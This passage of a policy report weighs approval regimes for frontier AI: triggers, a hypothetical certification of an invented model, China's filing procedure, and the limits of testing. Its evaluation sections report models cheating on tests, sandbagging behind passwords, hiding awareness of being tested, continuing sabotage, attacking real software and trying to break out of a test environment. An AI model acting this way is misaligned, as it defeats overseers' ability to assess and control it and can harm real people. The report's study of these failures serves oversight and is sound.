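| Established laboratory | 8 × 10²⁶ | $30 billion | $45 billion | Very large |
| Growing company | 2 × 10²⁶ | $900 million | $3 billion | Large |
| Research consortium | 3 × 10²⁶ | None | $2 billion | Frontier developer only |
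| Efficient laboratory | 9 × 10²⁵ | $6 billion | $11 billion | None |
| Start-up with a distilled model | 2 × 10²⁴ | $20 million | $40 million | None |
| Retailer with warehouse robots | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $300 billion | $12 billion | Very large |

The consortium has a larger model than the growing company but fewer obligations, because the extra obligations apply only to developers that meet both financial tests. It needs no safety framework, audit or IVO, even if it plans to publish the model's weights. The bill doesn't define gross revenue, however, so grants might count after all. The Commerce Department could issue an emergency order to the consortium, as it can to any frontier developer, but the order would achieve little once the weights were published.

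None of the rules apply to the efficient laboratory. It has spent $11 billion and may have an excellent model that reasons for a long time before answering, but it isn't a frontier developer because it has no training run above 10²⁶ operations. The start-up is exempt for the same reason, and an emergency order could not apply to its model, however dangerous the model was.

The retailer is the one company the bill covers needlessly. It trained a single mediocre language model for $300 million and spent the rest on robots, but the bill counts all spending attributable to AI development, whether or not it relates to frontier models.

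Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would handle some of these cases better. It would cover the efficient laboratory and leave out the retailer, whose robots are not general-purpose models. It would cover the consortium only if the consortium spent more than $1 billion in a single year, and it would still miss the start-up.

Under the bill, even the established laboratory, which is in the highest tier, needs a safety framework only for its frontier models. A small distilled model that it releases could therefore fall outside the framework. In what looks like a drafting slip, the bill also defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

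### Testing capability directly

To control models that can break into networks or help someone grow a pathogen, the obvious approach is to test for those abilities and require approval for any model that has them. This would cover the start-up's distilled model, which is capable enough to be dangerous, and exempt the retailer's mediocre one. A specialised model can be dangerous in one field while scoring badly on general tests. Training compute is also a poor guide to its danger, since Epoch found no publicly disclosed biology model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

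A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 combined compute and capability in a test that legislators later dropped. It would have covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As training became more efficient, the test would still have covered models that reached this level with less compute, but developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training.

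It is generally hard to predict whether a model will meet a capability trigger. A developer can plan how much compute it will use, but it may not know what a model can do until training ends, and the model may become dangerous before then. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought it under the law. Outside testing would remove that incentive, but every model would then have to be tested to find out whether it needs approval. A secret test, such as the classified benchmark that the United States uses for cyber capability, is harder to game, but it is also harder for honest developers to plan for.

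### Comparing a model with the best current ones

A relative trigger adjusts automatically as the best models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The paper proposes this definition for deciding what to audit, but an approval law could also use it. Epoch AI's database uses a simpler definition, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

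A threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the approval workload down. Epoch's median projection is that 11 models released in 2030 will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run, compared with dozens a year above 10²⁶ FLOP. The number still depends on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues note that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope, because last year's best score would be close to this year's, while a sudden advance would bring in many.

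The deeper problem with a relative trigger is that the harm a model can do doesn't depend on how it ranks against other models. Suppose a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen needs approval because it is among the best. If a rival releases an equally capable model two years later, that model will be well behind the frontier and need no approval, though it could do the same harm unless defences have improved. A relative trigger suits an authority that wants to learn about new abilities, but is much less suitable for keeping known ones off the market.

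### Combining the triggers

Since each trigger misses different cases, a law could use them at different stages. Developers above a compute or spending threshold would at first only have to notify the authority. Both measures are easy to apply and available early, and an unnecessary notification does little harm. A short test would then determine which models need full approval. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audits, with expert regulators who can grant exemptions quickly. The spending trigger should cover all of a large developer's models, including the small ones, because an efficient laboratory can build a capable model with little compute.

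The start-up would still have no duty to notify anyone, so the authority would have to hear about the model some other way, perhaps from the company whose outputs the model was trained on. The authority would also need a power like the European Commission's to designate a model below the threshold. If the start-up publishes the model's weights on the first day, a designation will come too late.

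## Taking a model through an approval procedure

A law that requires approval for certain models must also specify what the developer files, who reviews it, and what happens if approval is refused. The most detailed published design is *Certified Safe*, the proposal based on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of aircraft. Under this proposal, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would review each covered model in stages, from before training until after release. China has run a compulsory procedure since 2023, with many more applicants and a narrower purpose.

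This section uses an invented model, Heron, to show how the American design would work. Heron's developer plans to train it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and offer it through an app and an API. *Certified Safe* gives few durations, so Heron's dates are guesses.

### Permission to train

The developer first talks to the agency informally, while still choosing a design. Heron's talks begin in January 2027. Both sides learn early which features will be hard to show are safe, and have time to develop tests for them. On 1 March the developer files a report on the compute it plans to use. Only projects above 10²⁶ operations have to continue, so most leave the procedure at this point, but the agency may also require approval for a slightly smaller model or one with an unfamiliar design.

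The agency then appoints a board of independent machine-learning experts, its own senior inspectors and any consultants the board asks for. The board decides how closely to supervise the project, based on the developer's experience and how novel the model is. It also makes the decision at each later stage.

On 5 April the developer applies for authorisation to train. The application contains:

- a full description of the model's architecture, its training data and its planned uses;
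- a training schedule, with the number of operations;
- predictions of how the model will score on tests at various points during training, with a margin of error for each;
- safety measures, including frequent tests for dangerous abilities, that would still be adequate if the model turned out somewhat more capable than predicted;
- the security of the data centres and of every other place where the developer will keep the model.

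The board spends most of its effort on the predictions. Developers can use their experience with earlier models to estimate how a model's performance will rise with compute, and they can test saved copies of it, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. The board examines the reasoning behind the estimates, then uses the estimates to set the security level. A developer that overestimates the model's ability has to pay for protection it doesn't need, and may have to stop training partway through if its estimate is too low. If the board can't verify the reasoning, it will probably refuse the application. Heron's board takes eight weeks to approve the application, and training starts on 31 May.

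### Monitored training and the list of requirements

During training, inspectors check that the run matches the authorisation and that the promised safety and security measures are in place. The developer tests each checkpoint and compares the results with its predictions.

Suppose that in mid-July, six weeks into a planned 16-week training run, Heron is finding software vulnerabilities far more often than its developer predicted. The developer has to revise its predictions and may have to strengthen its security, but it doesn't have to explain the difference, since it may not know the cause. The board can also order a pause. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best existing ones only a third of the way through training. The board can also pause a run if the new predictions would have led it to refuse authorisation. Heron's board stops the run for two weeks while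 the developer restricts access to the weights.

Meanwhile the agency and the developer write two documents together. The agency leads on the certification basis, which lists the requirements the model must meet before release. The developer leads on the certification plan, which sets out an experiment or argument to show that the model meets each requirement.

The format comes from aviation, where the items are specific. For example, emergency lights in a passenger aircraft must keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and it set 32 for the Airbus A380. Heron's list might set a maximum rate of biased answers on a standard test and, after what happened in July, a special condition on finding vulnerabilities. A model that only the developer's trusted employees will use might need fewer requirements about bias.

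Planners can save time by writing the list of requirements during the months a large model takes to train. Drug trials, by contrast, can take years, partly because researchers design each phase using the results of the one before, and the FDA can take up to 30 days to review the plans.

### Experiments, decision and duties after release

Heron finishes training on 4 October, and the requirements and the plan are ready two weeks later. The developer runs most of the experiments and submits each result as it comes in. The agency observes some of the experiments, repeats a sample without having to tell the developer which ones, and builds up its own private tests over time. Similarly, FAA pilots fly new aircraft themselves. The agency needs full access to the model, including its weights, so that it can repeat any experiment the developer could run.

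For some requirements, the developer needs an argument as well as a score. No single number can show that Heron would be of little help to someone making a pathogen, so the developer has to combine several kinds of evidence, such as test results and trials of its safeguards, into a safety case. The board then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, a step aviation regulators call a finding of compliance.

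The board can ask for more evidence, or conclude that the model can't meet a requirement as it stands. The developer can then change the model or its release plans. Retraining slows the review because it means repeating a large share of the tests. In December, Heron passes its biology tests in its ordinary form but fails after testers fine-tune it through the API. The developer decides not to offer fine-tuning, which adds three weeks to the review instead of the several months that retraining would have added.

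On 31 January 2028 the agency issues a deployment card, which permits Heron's release through the app and an API without fine-tuning. Any other deployment is illegal. The card can also require outside monitoring, an emergency shutdown procedure or specific security measures.

A companion document sets out the developer's duties after release. The developer and the agency keep testing Heron with the latest methods, because new software built around an unchanged model can make it more capable. The developer reports harmful incidents and near misses, and notifies the agency when it plans to fine-tune the model to fix a safety problem. Inspectors visit, and the agency can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

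The table compares Heron's calendar with what the developer might have done without approval, assuming six weeks of its own testing before release.

| | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts | 5 April 2027 | 31 May 2027 |
| Training ends | 26 July 2027 | 4 October 2027 |
| Release | 6 September 2027 | 31 January 2028 |

The procedure delays Heron by 21 weeks, with eight before training, two during the pause and 11 afterwards. Without the July surprise and the failed biology test, the delay would have been 16 weeks.

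### Why approval at release comes late

Requiring authorisation before training means the security check takes place before there are any weights to steal. If the agency only decided on release, Heron's weights would exist for months before anyone outside the company had checked how well the company protected them. Even an unfinished checkpoint may be valuable to a thief. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, and judged in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a hostile state requires more security.

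Approval at release also doesn't cover a developer's internal use of its model, a gap that is less of a problem for drug and aircraft regulators. A drug company gains very little from a new medicine until it can sell it, whereas an AI developer may gain most from a model while nobody else has it.

*Certified Safe* therefore counts internal use as a deployment that needs approval. If this rule were applied strictly, the developer could do nothing with Heron except test it during the 17 weeks between the end of training and the decision, and would be strongly tempted to cheat. A separate, earlier card for internal use, with requirements about security and containment, would work better. The design could include one because its requirements already vary with where the model will run.

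In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) likewise consider separate approvals for training a model, giving access to it through an API and publishing its weights. They point to nuclear reactors, which need a permit for construction and a separate licence for operation.

The main drawback of deciding before training is that the board can rely only on predictions. It may refuse a harmless project, or approve a dangerous one because its estimates were wrong, although the checkpoint tests give it another chance to catch the danger. Belfield thinks the extra burden would be small, since companies already plan carefully and assess risks before such an expensive run. This is plausible for the paperwork but not for the time spent waiting for a decision. The developer also has to hand over its architecture and training data, which are among its most valuable secrets, so a leak from the agency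 could do more commercial damage than the delay.

*Certified Safe* accepts that the law might at first cover only release, with approval before training added later as models become more attractive to thieves. Frontier models can already break into networks, so there is little reason to delay security requirements. But a law could require secure data centres, and inspections of them, without requiring a board to approve every training run.

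### Five unsolved problems

Salvador grades 12 challenges to the design and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval can't succeed without significant further work on them.

A developer might deploy a model that the agency never approved. It could get a certificate for one model and serve its customers another, or secretly give its engineers Heron as soon as training ended. It could also submit a model that hides its abilities. Researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. Volkswagen similarly made 11 million diesel vehicles that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned the truth when an employee defied instructions and told them. *Certified Safe* recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, and developing hardware that can verify what a data centre has trained.

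Developers have a reason to follow the agency's rules, because their models soon become outdated and they will need its approval for the next ones. Drug companies are in a similar position. The incentive fails if a developer believes its current model is so valuable that later approvals hardly matter.

Writing a complete list of requirements is also very difficult. The FAA's rules for large aircraft contain thousands of conditions, including one that a flight attendant be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. Aviation regulators have had decades of flights and accidents to learn from. For AI, much of the list would have to cover harms that haven't happened yet, and two weaknesses that look minor separately may be dangerous together. An early list would have to rely on broad principles, which leave more to the board's judgement and make its decisions harder to predict.

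Even a well-written requirement needs a test that can show whether the model meets it. Drug regulators base their risk estimates on large trials and about a century of records. The FAA requires commercial space launch operators to show by calculation that the expected number of casualties is no more than 0.0001. Nobody can reliably calculate such a figure for a language model, and tests of models are much less dependable than flight tests.

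The compute threshold also becomes less meaningful as training gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that a model with the abilities expected at 10²⁶ operations cost over $150 million to train in 2024, but would cost $1 million by 2028 and under $100,000 before 2030. Salvador proposes tiers with lighter duties for less risky models, and would let the agency adjust the threshold.

Delay is the last of the five. *Certified Safe* assumes that no developer's lead lasts longer than a year. Heron's 21-week delay would use up 40 percent of a one-year lead over foreign rivals that don't need approval. Agencies can become faster with practice. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, though that is still more than twice Heron's delay.

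Two of the grades now look optimistic. Salvador rates the risk that the agency would have too many developers to supervise as minor, because so few could afford a frontier model. Epoch's later projection of dozens of new models a year above 10²⁶ operations makes this much less certain. Salvador also treats secret training as easy to detect, partly because the 2023 executive order required large data centres to report their location and computing power. That order has since been revoked, so the agency would need a new law to get the reports, although a large training run is still hard to hide.

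### China's filing procedure

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had accepted 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it had accepted 1,245, according to its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). It added 133 in September and October, a rate of about 800 a year.

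The legal basis is a set of interim measures that the government issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, the quoted phrase covers chatbots and image generators that the public can use, and sometimes products meant only for businesses.

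AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for companies entering the Chinese market, explains that a company must complete the full filing if it developed or fine-tuned the model it uses, or runs its own copy. If its product only calls a model that someone else has filed, the company just has to register with the local office. Local offices had registered 955 such products by the end of October. Every product on the market must display the name and number of the filed model it uses.

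*Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a typical chatbot needs two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the generative AI service. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the algorithm filing as easy and largely a formality. The article is based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

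The filing for the service is much harder. The company submits a report on its own security assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts to test the model before launch. The provincial office reviews the application first, then the national regulator does. Bit Wise reports conflicting claims about whether provincial offices test the model themselves or only forward the documents, and some lawyers said the regulator had outsourced the testing.

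Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System*, a compliance guide from May 2026, estimates that the whole process takes three to six months. It may be faster in Beijing, where officials said in February that individual guidance for applicants had cut the average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

### The test questions and their pass rates

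China's current national standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), or "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended standard, so it has force because regulators refer to it when they enforce the rules.

According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer. Testers use 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent, or 285. The company needs another 500 questions that the model should answer. In a sample of 300, it may refuse no more than 5 percent, or 15. The second test rules out models that pass the first by refusing everything remotely sensitive. A broader bank of questions covers 31 categories of risk. The company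 must also update its list of blocked keywords every week.

These pass rates make more sense for offensive or forbidden speech than for catastrophic misuse, because a censor may be able to tolerate an occasional forbidden answer, while a person building a weapon may need only one good answer. If a model refuses 95 percent of requests for help with a weapon, someone who tries 20 differently worded requests has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

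It is unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation and summary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

### How registration became approval

On paper, China's procedure began as registration after launch. Rules from 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in a news or video feed, gave companies ten working days to file after starting a service. The 2023 measures refer to those rules. A draft from April 2023 would have required every provider to pass a security assessment before launch. Tech Jacks Solutions recounts that Baidu, Xiaomi and others objected, and the final text limited the assessment to services that could influence public opinion.

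Scholars have disagreed about how close registration is to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang described a system in which many companies merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan thought regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise quotes both, and the interviews mostly support Sheehan. Officials test public-facing models before launch and can send a company back to fine-tune its model again, sometimes for several rounds.

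A company can't formally fail, but adjusts the model and tries again, possibly for a long time. The regulator publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many companies gave up or how often officials were wrong. Officials gained this power without a licensing law, because they could delay an acknowledgement that companies needed. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that "practice started first" and that formal law might follow.

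The interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers said then that the procedure kept changing. The regulator was struggling with the number of filings and considering a fuller review for high-risk models only. It now has a national standard to refer to and has kept up with many more services.

### Political content and catastrophic risk

Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the tests focus on content. The 2023 measures require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", and the standard's annex of risks is about training data and generated content. A draft standard on training data shows that officials define safety broadly. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, their definition includes protecting people from physical harm, preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of Communist Party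 rule.

Some of this overlaps with catastrophic risk, since a model that refuses to explain how to make explosives is safer in any country. But testing a model's answers reveals very little about whether an agent can break into a network or escape from its test environment. In the World Internet Conference's November report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), Chinese and foreign experts recommend something closer to the American design. They want tests for dangerous abilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. They also say that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood.

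China's experience shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services a year before launch without stopping companies from releasing new ones. It is weaker evidence that an agency could review frontier models for catastrophic risk at that rate, because asking a chatbot a few hundred questions takes much less work than Heron's experiments. The Chinese procedure also covers only services offered to the public, so Heron's developer could have trained the model in China and used it internally without filing anything under the 2023 measures.

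## Testing the model and judging the evidence

The board reviewing an application like Heron's has four main sources of evidence: tests of what the model can do, attempts to break its safeguards, inspection of its internal workings, and a review of how its developer operates. Even if these turn up no problems, they offer only limited reassurance, so the board has to decide how much doubt to accept.

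### What each source can show

In a capability test, evaluators give the model a task and see whether it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests hacking ability by having models search a simulated computer system for a hidden string of characters. Refusals would hide a model's ability, so evaluators usually want a version with few or no safeguards. Five American developers have agreed to give CAISI such versions, according to the May 2026 article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

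A model that completes the task without cheating has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence because the model may only have lacked the right instructions, software or time. A more patient user may get better results from it.

A model's successes can also mislead evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes successfully half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude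 that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Every model that AISI has checked for cheating has tried it, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models, from 7.8 percent of test runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, and its written reasoning often omits the cheating. AISI therefore reviews the records by hand with help from an automated monitor, and this review slows testing.

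Evaluators also try to get past the refusals of the version that the public will use. When an attack succeeds, the developer can often fix the weakness it exposed, but failed attacks don't prove that the safeguards are sound, because evaluators have limited time and far more people will try after release. In June 2026, another company found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5.

Evaluators inspect a model's internals by looking at its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. They often use a probe, a small program trained to recognise something, such as lying, from these numbers. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of a model's deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones.

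Probes are worse at detecting deception that their makers didn't anticipate. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the benefit of internal access came from a single layer of activations. For kinds of lie missing from the training examples, larger probes helped, but access to more layers didn't always help. Internal access mattered more for catching a developer that dishonestly answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input.

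Reviewers of company procedures read documents and logs and interview staff. They can find problems that no test of the model would reveal, such as poor protection of the weights or a habit of ignoring the company's own release rules, but they learn little about what the model can do. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors correctly assess the part they examined but draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. For example, the public model may be well controlled while an internal one has much broader permissions, or the developer may add a tool or loosen a filter a week after the test.

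### Finding no danger and ruling it out

To rule out a danger, an authority needs evidence that would be very unlikely if the danger existed. Few tests of frontier models provide such evidence.

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Claude models in 297 scenarios where the model worked as a research agent inside an AI company. None of the models sabotaged the work spontaneously.

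Suppose the 297 scenarios were a random sample of real research tasks and each model attempted each one once. A model that sabotaged 1 percent of its tasks would still have a 5 percent chance (0.99²⁹⁷) of a clean record, so a clean record would rule out sabotage rates above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But a model that passed could still commit nearly 1,000 acts of sabotage a month if a company gave it 100,000 tasks in that time.

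The real evidence is weaker than this, because the scenarios are not a random sample and all four models could reliably tell them from real use when asked. AISI therefore said it couldn't rule out different behaviour outside the tests. It also ran a second test, which put the models in the middle of a sabotage attempt and revealed differences that an authority would not have seen from the first test alone. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7.

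### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that AISI staff helped to write, measured how well 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Their scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. A score of 0.76 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model scored highest.

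Models have also become less likely to say when they suspect a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. It said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Evaluators who read a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion will therefore miss most cases.

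It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. OpenAI says the awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the other episodes. But the researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes, and an obviously hazardous scene might make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

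Some evaluators already doubt that they can interpret good results. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, the testing company Apollo Research saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. Ordinary testing before release can't settle whether such a model had improved or was hiding its misbehavior.

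In one of AISI's own tests, a model attacked real people's software. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. An authority should do the same, because a model can do real harm while wrongly believing that its targets are simulated.

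More realistic tests help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that simulated use brought GPT-5.2's rates of test awareness to within 2.6 times those in actual use, much closer than traditional tests did. But evaluators can't easily simulate situations that haven't happened yet, including many of the catastrophic ones.

### What auditors would need for more confidence

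Seth and Sankarapu think governments are relying on behavioural tests to support claims that such tests can't establish. They argue that recent rules increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape human control. Behavioural tests record only what a model does, so a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as one that never had it. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile assurance" when the evidence doesn't support it or independent examiners can't reproduce the check, though the claim may well be true.

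They accept behavioural tests for measuring bias and for showing that an ability is present. They also consider the objection that aircraft and medical devices are judged on similar evidence. They answer that physics and chemistry limit how those products can fail, and that nobody has found comparable limits for frontier AI.

The argument is strongest against a model that recognises every test and never slips. Current models do slip, as the cheating results show, so a well-designed test should still change an authority's estimate of the danger. The paper also interprets existing law as requiring more than it does. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which they can do without proving that a model has no hidden objective. A law that made approval depend on whether a model is "safe" would come much closer to requiring that proof, which nobody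 can provide.

Seth and Sankarapu want the law to state what behavioural evidence can establish, and want voluntary trials to add evidence from models' internals. An independent examiner would check a developer's probes, disable parts of the model to see whether its refusals depend on them, and compare the model before and after safety training. They think some of this is already feasible inside secure hardware for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest ones. They take most seriously the objection that evidence from internals could turn out just as fragile as behavioural evidence, in which case they say governments should demand narrower claims.

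Brundage and colleagues had offered a different answer four months earlier. Under their four-level proposal, auditors would state how much confidence each audit supports, and would get more time and access where the stakes are higher.

| Assurance level | Duration | Example of a conclusion | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
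| 2, moderate | Months | Auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Auditors have continuous sight of all major training runs and deployments | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware records confirm compliance, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

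Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they thought that, with significant investment, the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year.

The example conclusions are useful templates for an approval law. The first states what the auditors did, for how long, and what they failed to find, and is clearly not a guarantee. But the proposal only partly answers Seth and Sankarapu's argument. Much of the confidence added at the upper levels is that the company isn't deceiving its auditors. A model might also deceive the company itself. The proposal includes research on model internals at those levels, but that research still has to succeed.

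### Mistakes in 40 applications

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an authority receives 40 applications in a year and that two of the models are dangerous. Its tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models and clear 90 percent of safe ones. Over many such years, the average results would be:

| | Held back | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Safe | 3.8 | 34.2 | 38 |
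| Total | 5.4 | 34.6 | 40 |

Seven in ten of the models held back are safe, even though the tests are right about most models. This is because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. A model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous before the test. That chance rises to 30 percent if it fails (1.6 ÷ 5.4) and falls to about 1.2 percent if it passes (0.4 ÷ 34.6).

Whether 1.2 percent is low enough depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *B* the benefit lost by refusing a safe model, and *H* the net harm of releasing a dangerous one. Release then brings an average benefit of (1 − *p*)*B* and an average harm of *pH*. The authority should refuse when the harm is larger:

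*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If a dangerous release would do 100 times as much harm as a safe one does good, releasing a model is worthwhile only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1/101, or about 1 percent. Even for a model that has passed the tests, the chance is higher than that. The authority would have to refuse all 40 applications, because releasing the 34.6 models that passed would bring benefits of 34.2*B* and harm of 40*B*.

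The results of these tests affect the decision only if *H* is between about 2.4 and 86 times *B*. Below that range, the authority should approve even models that fail, and above it, the authority should refuse even models that pass. Paying for tests makes sense only if some possible result would change the decision.

Catching more dangerous models helps more than failing fewer safe ones. Raising the share of dangerous models caught from 80 to 83 percent would make a pass just good enough at 100 to 1, but keeping it at 80 percent and never failing a safe model would not. At 1,000 to 1, the tests would have to catch more than 98 percent of dangerous models.

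Test awareness, by contrast, raises the risk. If half of the dangerous models that the tests would have caught recognised the test and hid their abilities, 1.2 dangerous models would pass on average, and the chance that any given passed model is dangerous would rise to 3.4 percent. Running a second, equally good test on the models that pass would normally cut that chance from 1.2 percent to about 0.3 percent, provided the two tests make independent mistakes. But a model that hid its abilities in one test would probably hide them in the other, so a second test of a different kind, such as a probe, would help more.

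The calculation requires numbers that nobody has. To measure the 80 percent, evaluators would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous. They can train models to hide an ability and see whether the tests find it, but these may not resemble the dangerous models that developers would submit. The share of submitted models that are dangerous is also a guess. If it were one in 50 instead of one in 20, a model that passed would have only a 0.45 percent chance of being dangerous, well under the bar.

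The rule also treats all dangerous models as equally harmful, and a single catastrophe as no worse than many small losses with the same total. It allows only two decisions, although an authority could permit a narrower release, as Heron's board did when it excluded fine-tuning. *H* is a net figure, so it shrinks if people can download an equally dangerous model from abroad, which raises the threshold. Even so, an authority that wrote down its estimates would have to defend them, and it is harder to demand a defense from one that simply declares a model safe.

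### Money, staff and time

The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI has about $15 million a year, counting a $10 million appropriation for 2026 and a share of a $10 million loan that covers two years. The entire budget would pay for 43 technical employees, at IFP's estimated full cost of about $350,000 each. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year and that one able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. Sexton wants at least $100 million.

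IFP's cost estimate covers CAISI's present tasks, which don't include deciding on every frontier release. The audit estimates of Brundage and colleagues give a rough idea of what that extra work would cost. At the first level of assurance, 40 reviews would cost $12 million to $24 million, which could use up CAISI's entire budget. At the second level, they would cost $40 million or more, and reviewing the nearly 70 new models a year implied by Epoch's projection would cost at least $70 million. A budget of $100 million would cover that, with some left for developing new tests. The third level would probably be too expensive to apply to more than a few companies.

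Secure computing adds to the cost. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI and giving it its own high-security computing facilities, at a cost of $67 million to $155 million a year plus $155 million to $275 million for setup. An agency that holds the weights of several companies' best models would be an obvious target for thieves.

Testers also have to keep models inside the test environment. When AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible hacking task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. AISI later paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume around the start of October, after AISI had tightened internet access and begun monitoring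 tests in real time. Under an approval law, a similar pause would delay every developer waiting for a decision, unless the authority decided without the tests.

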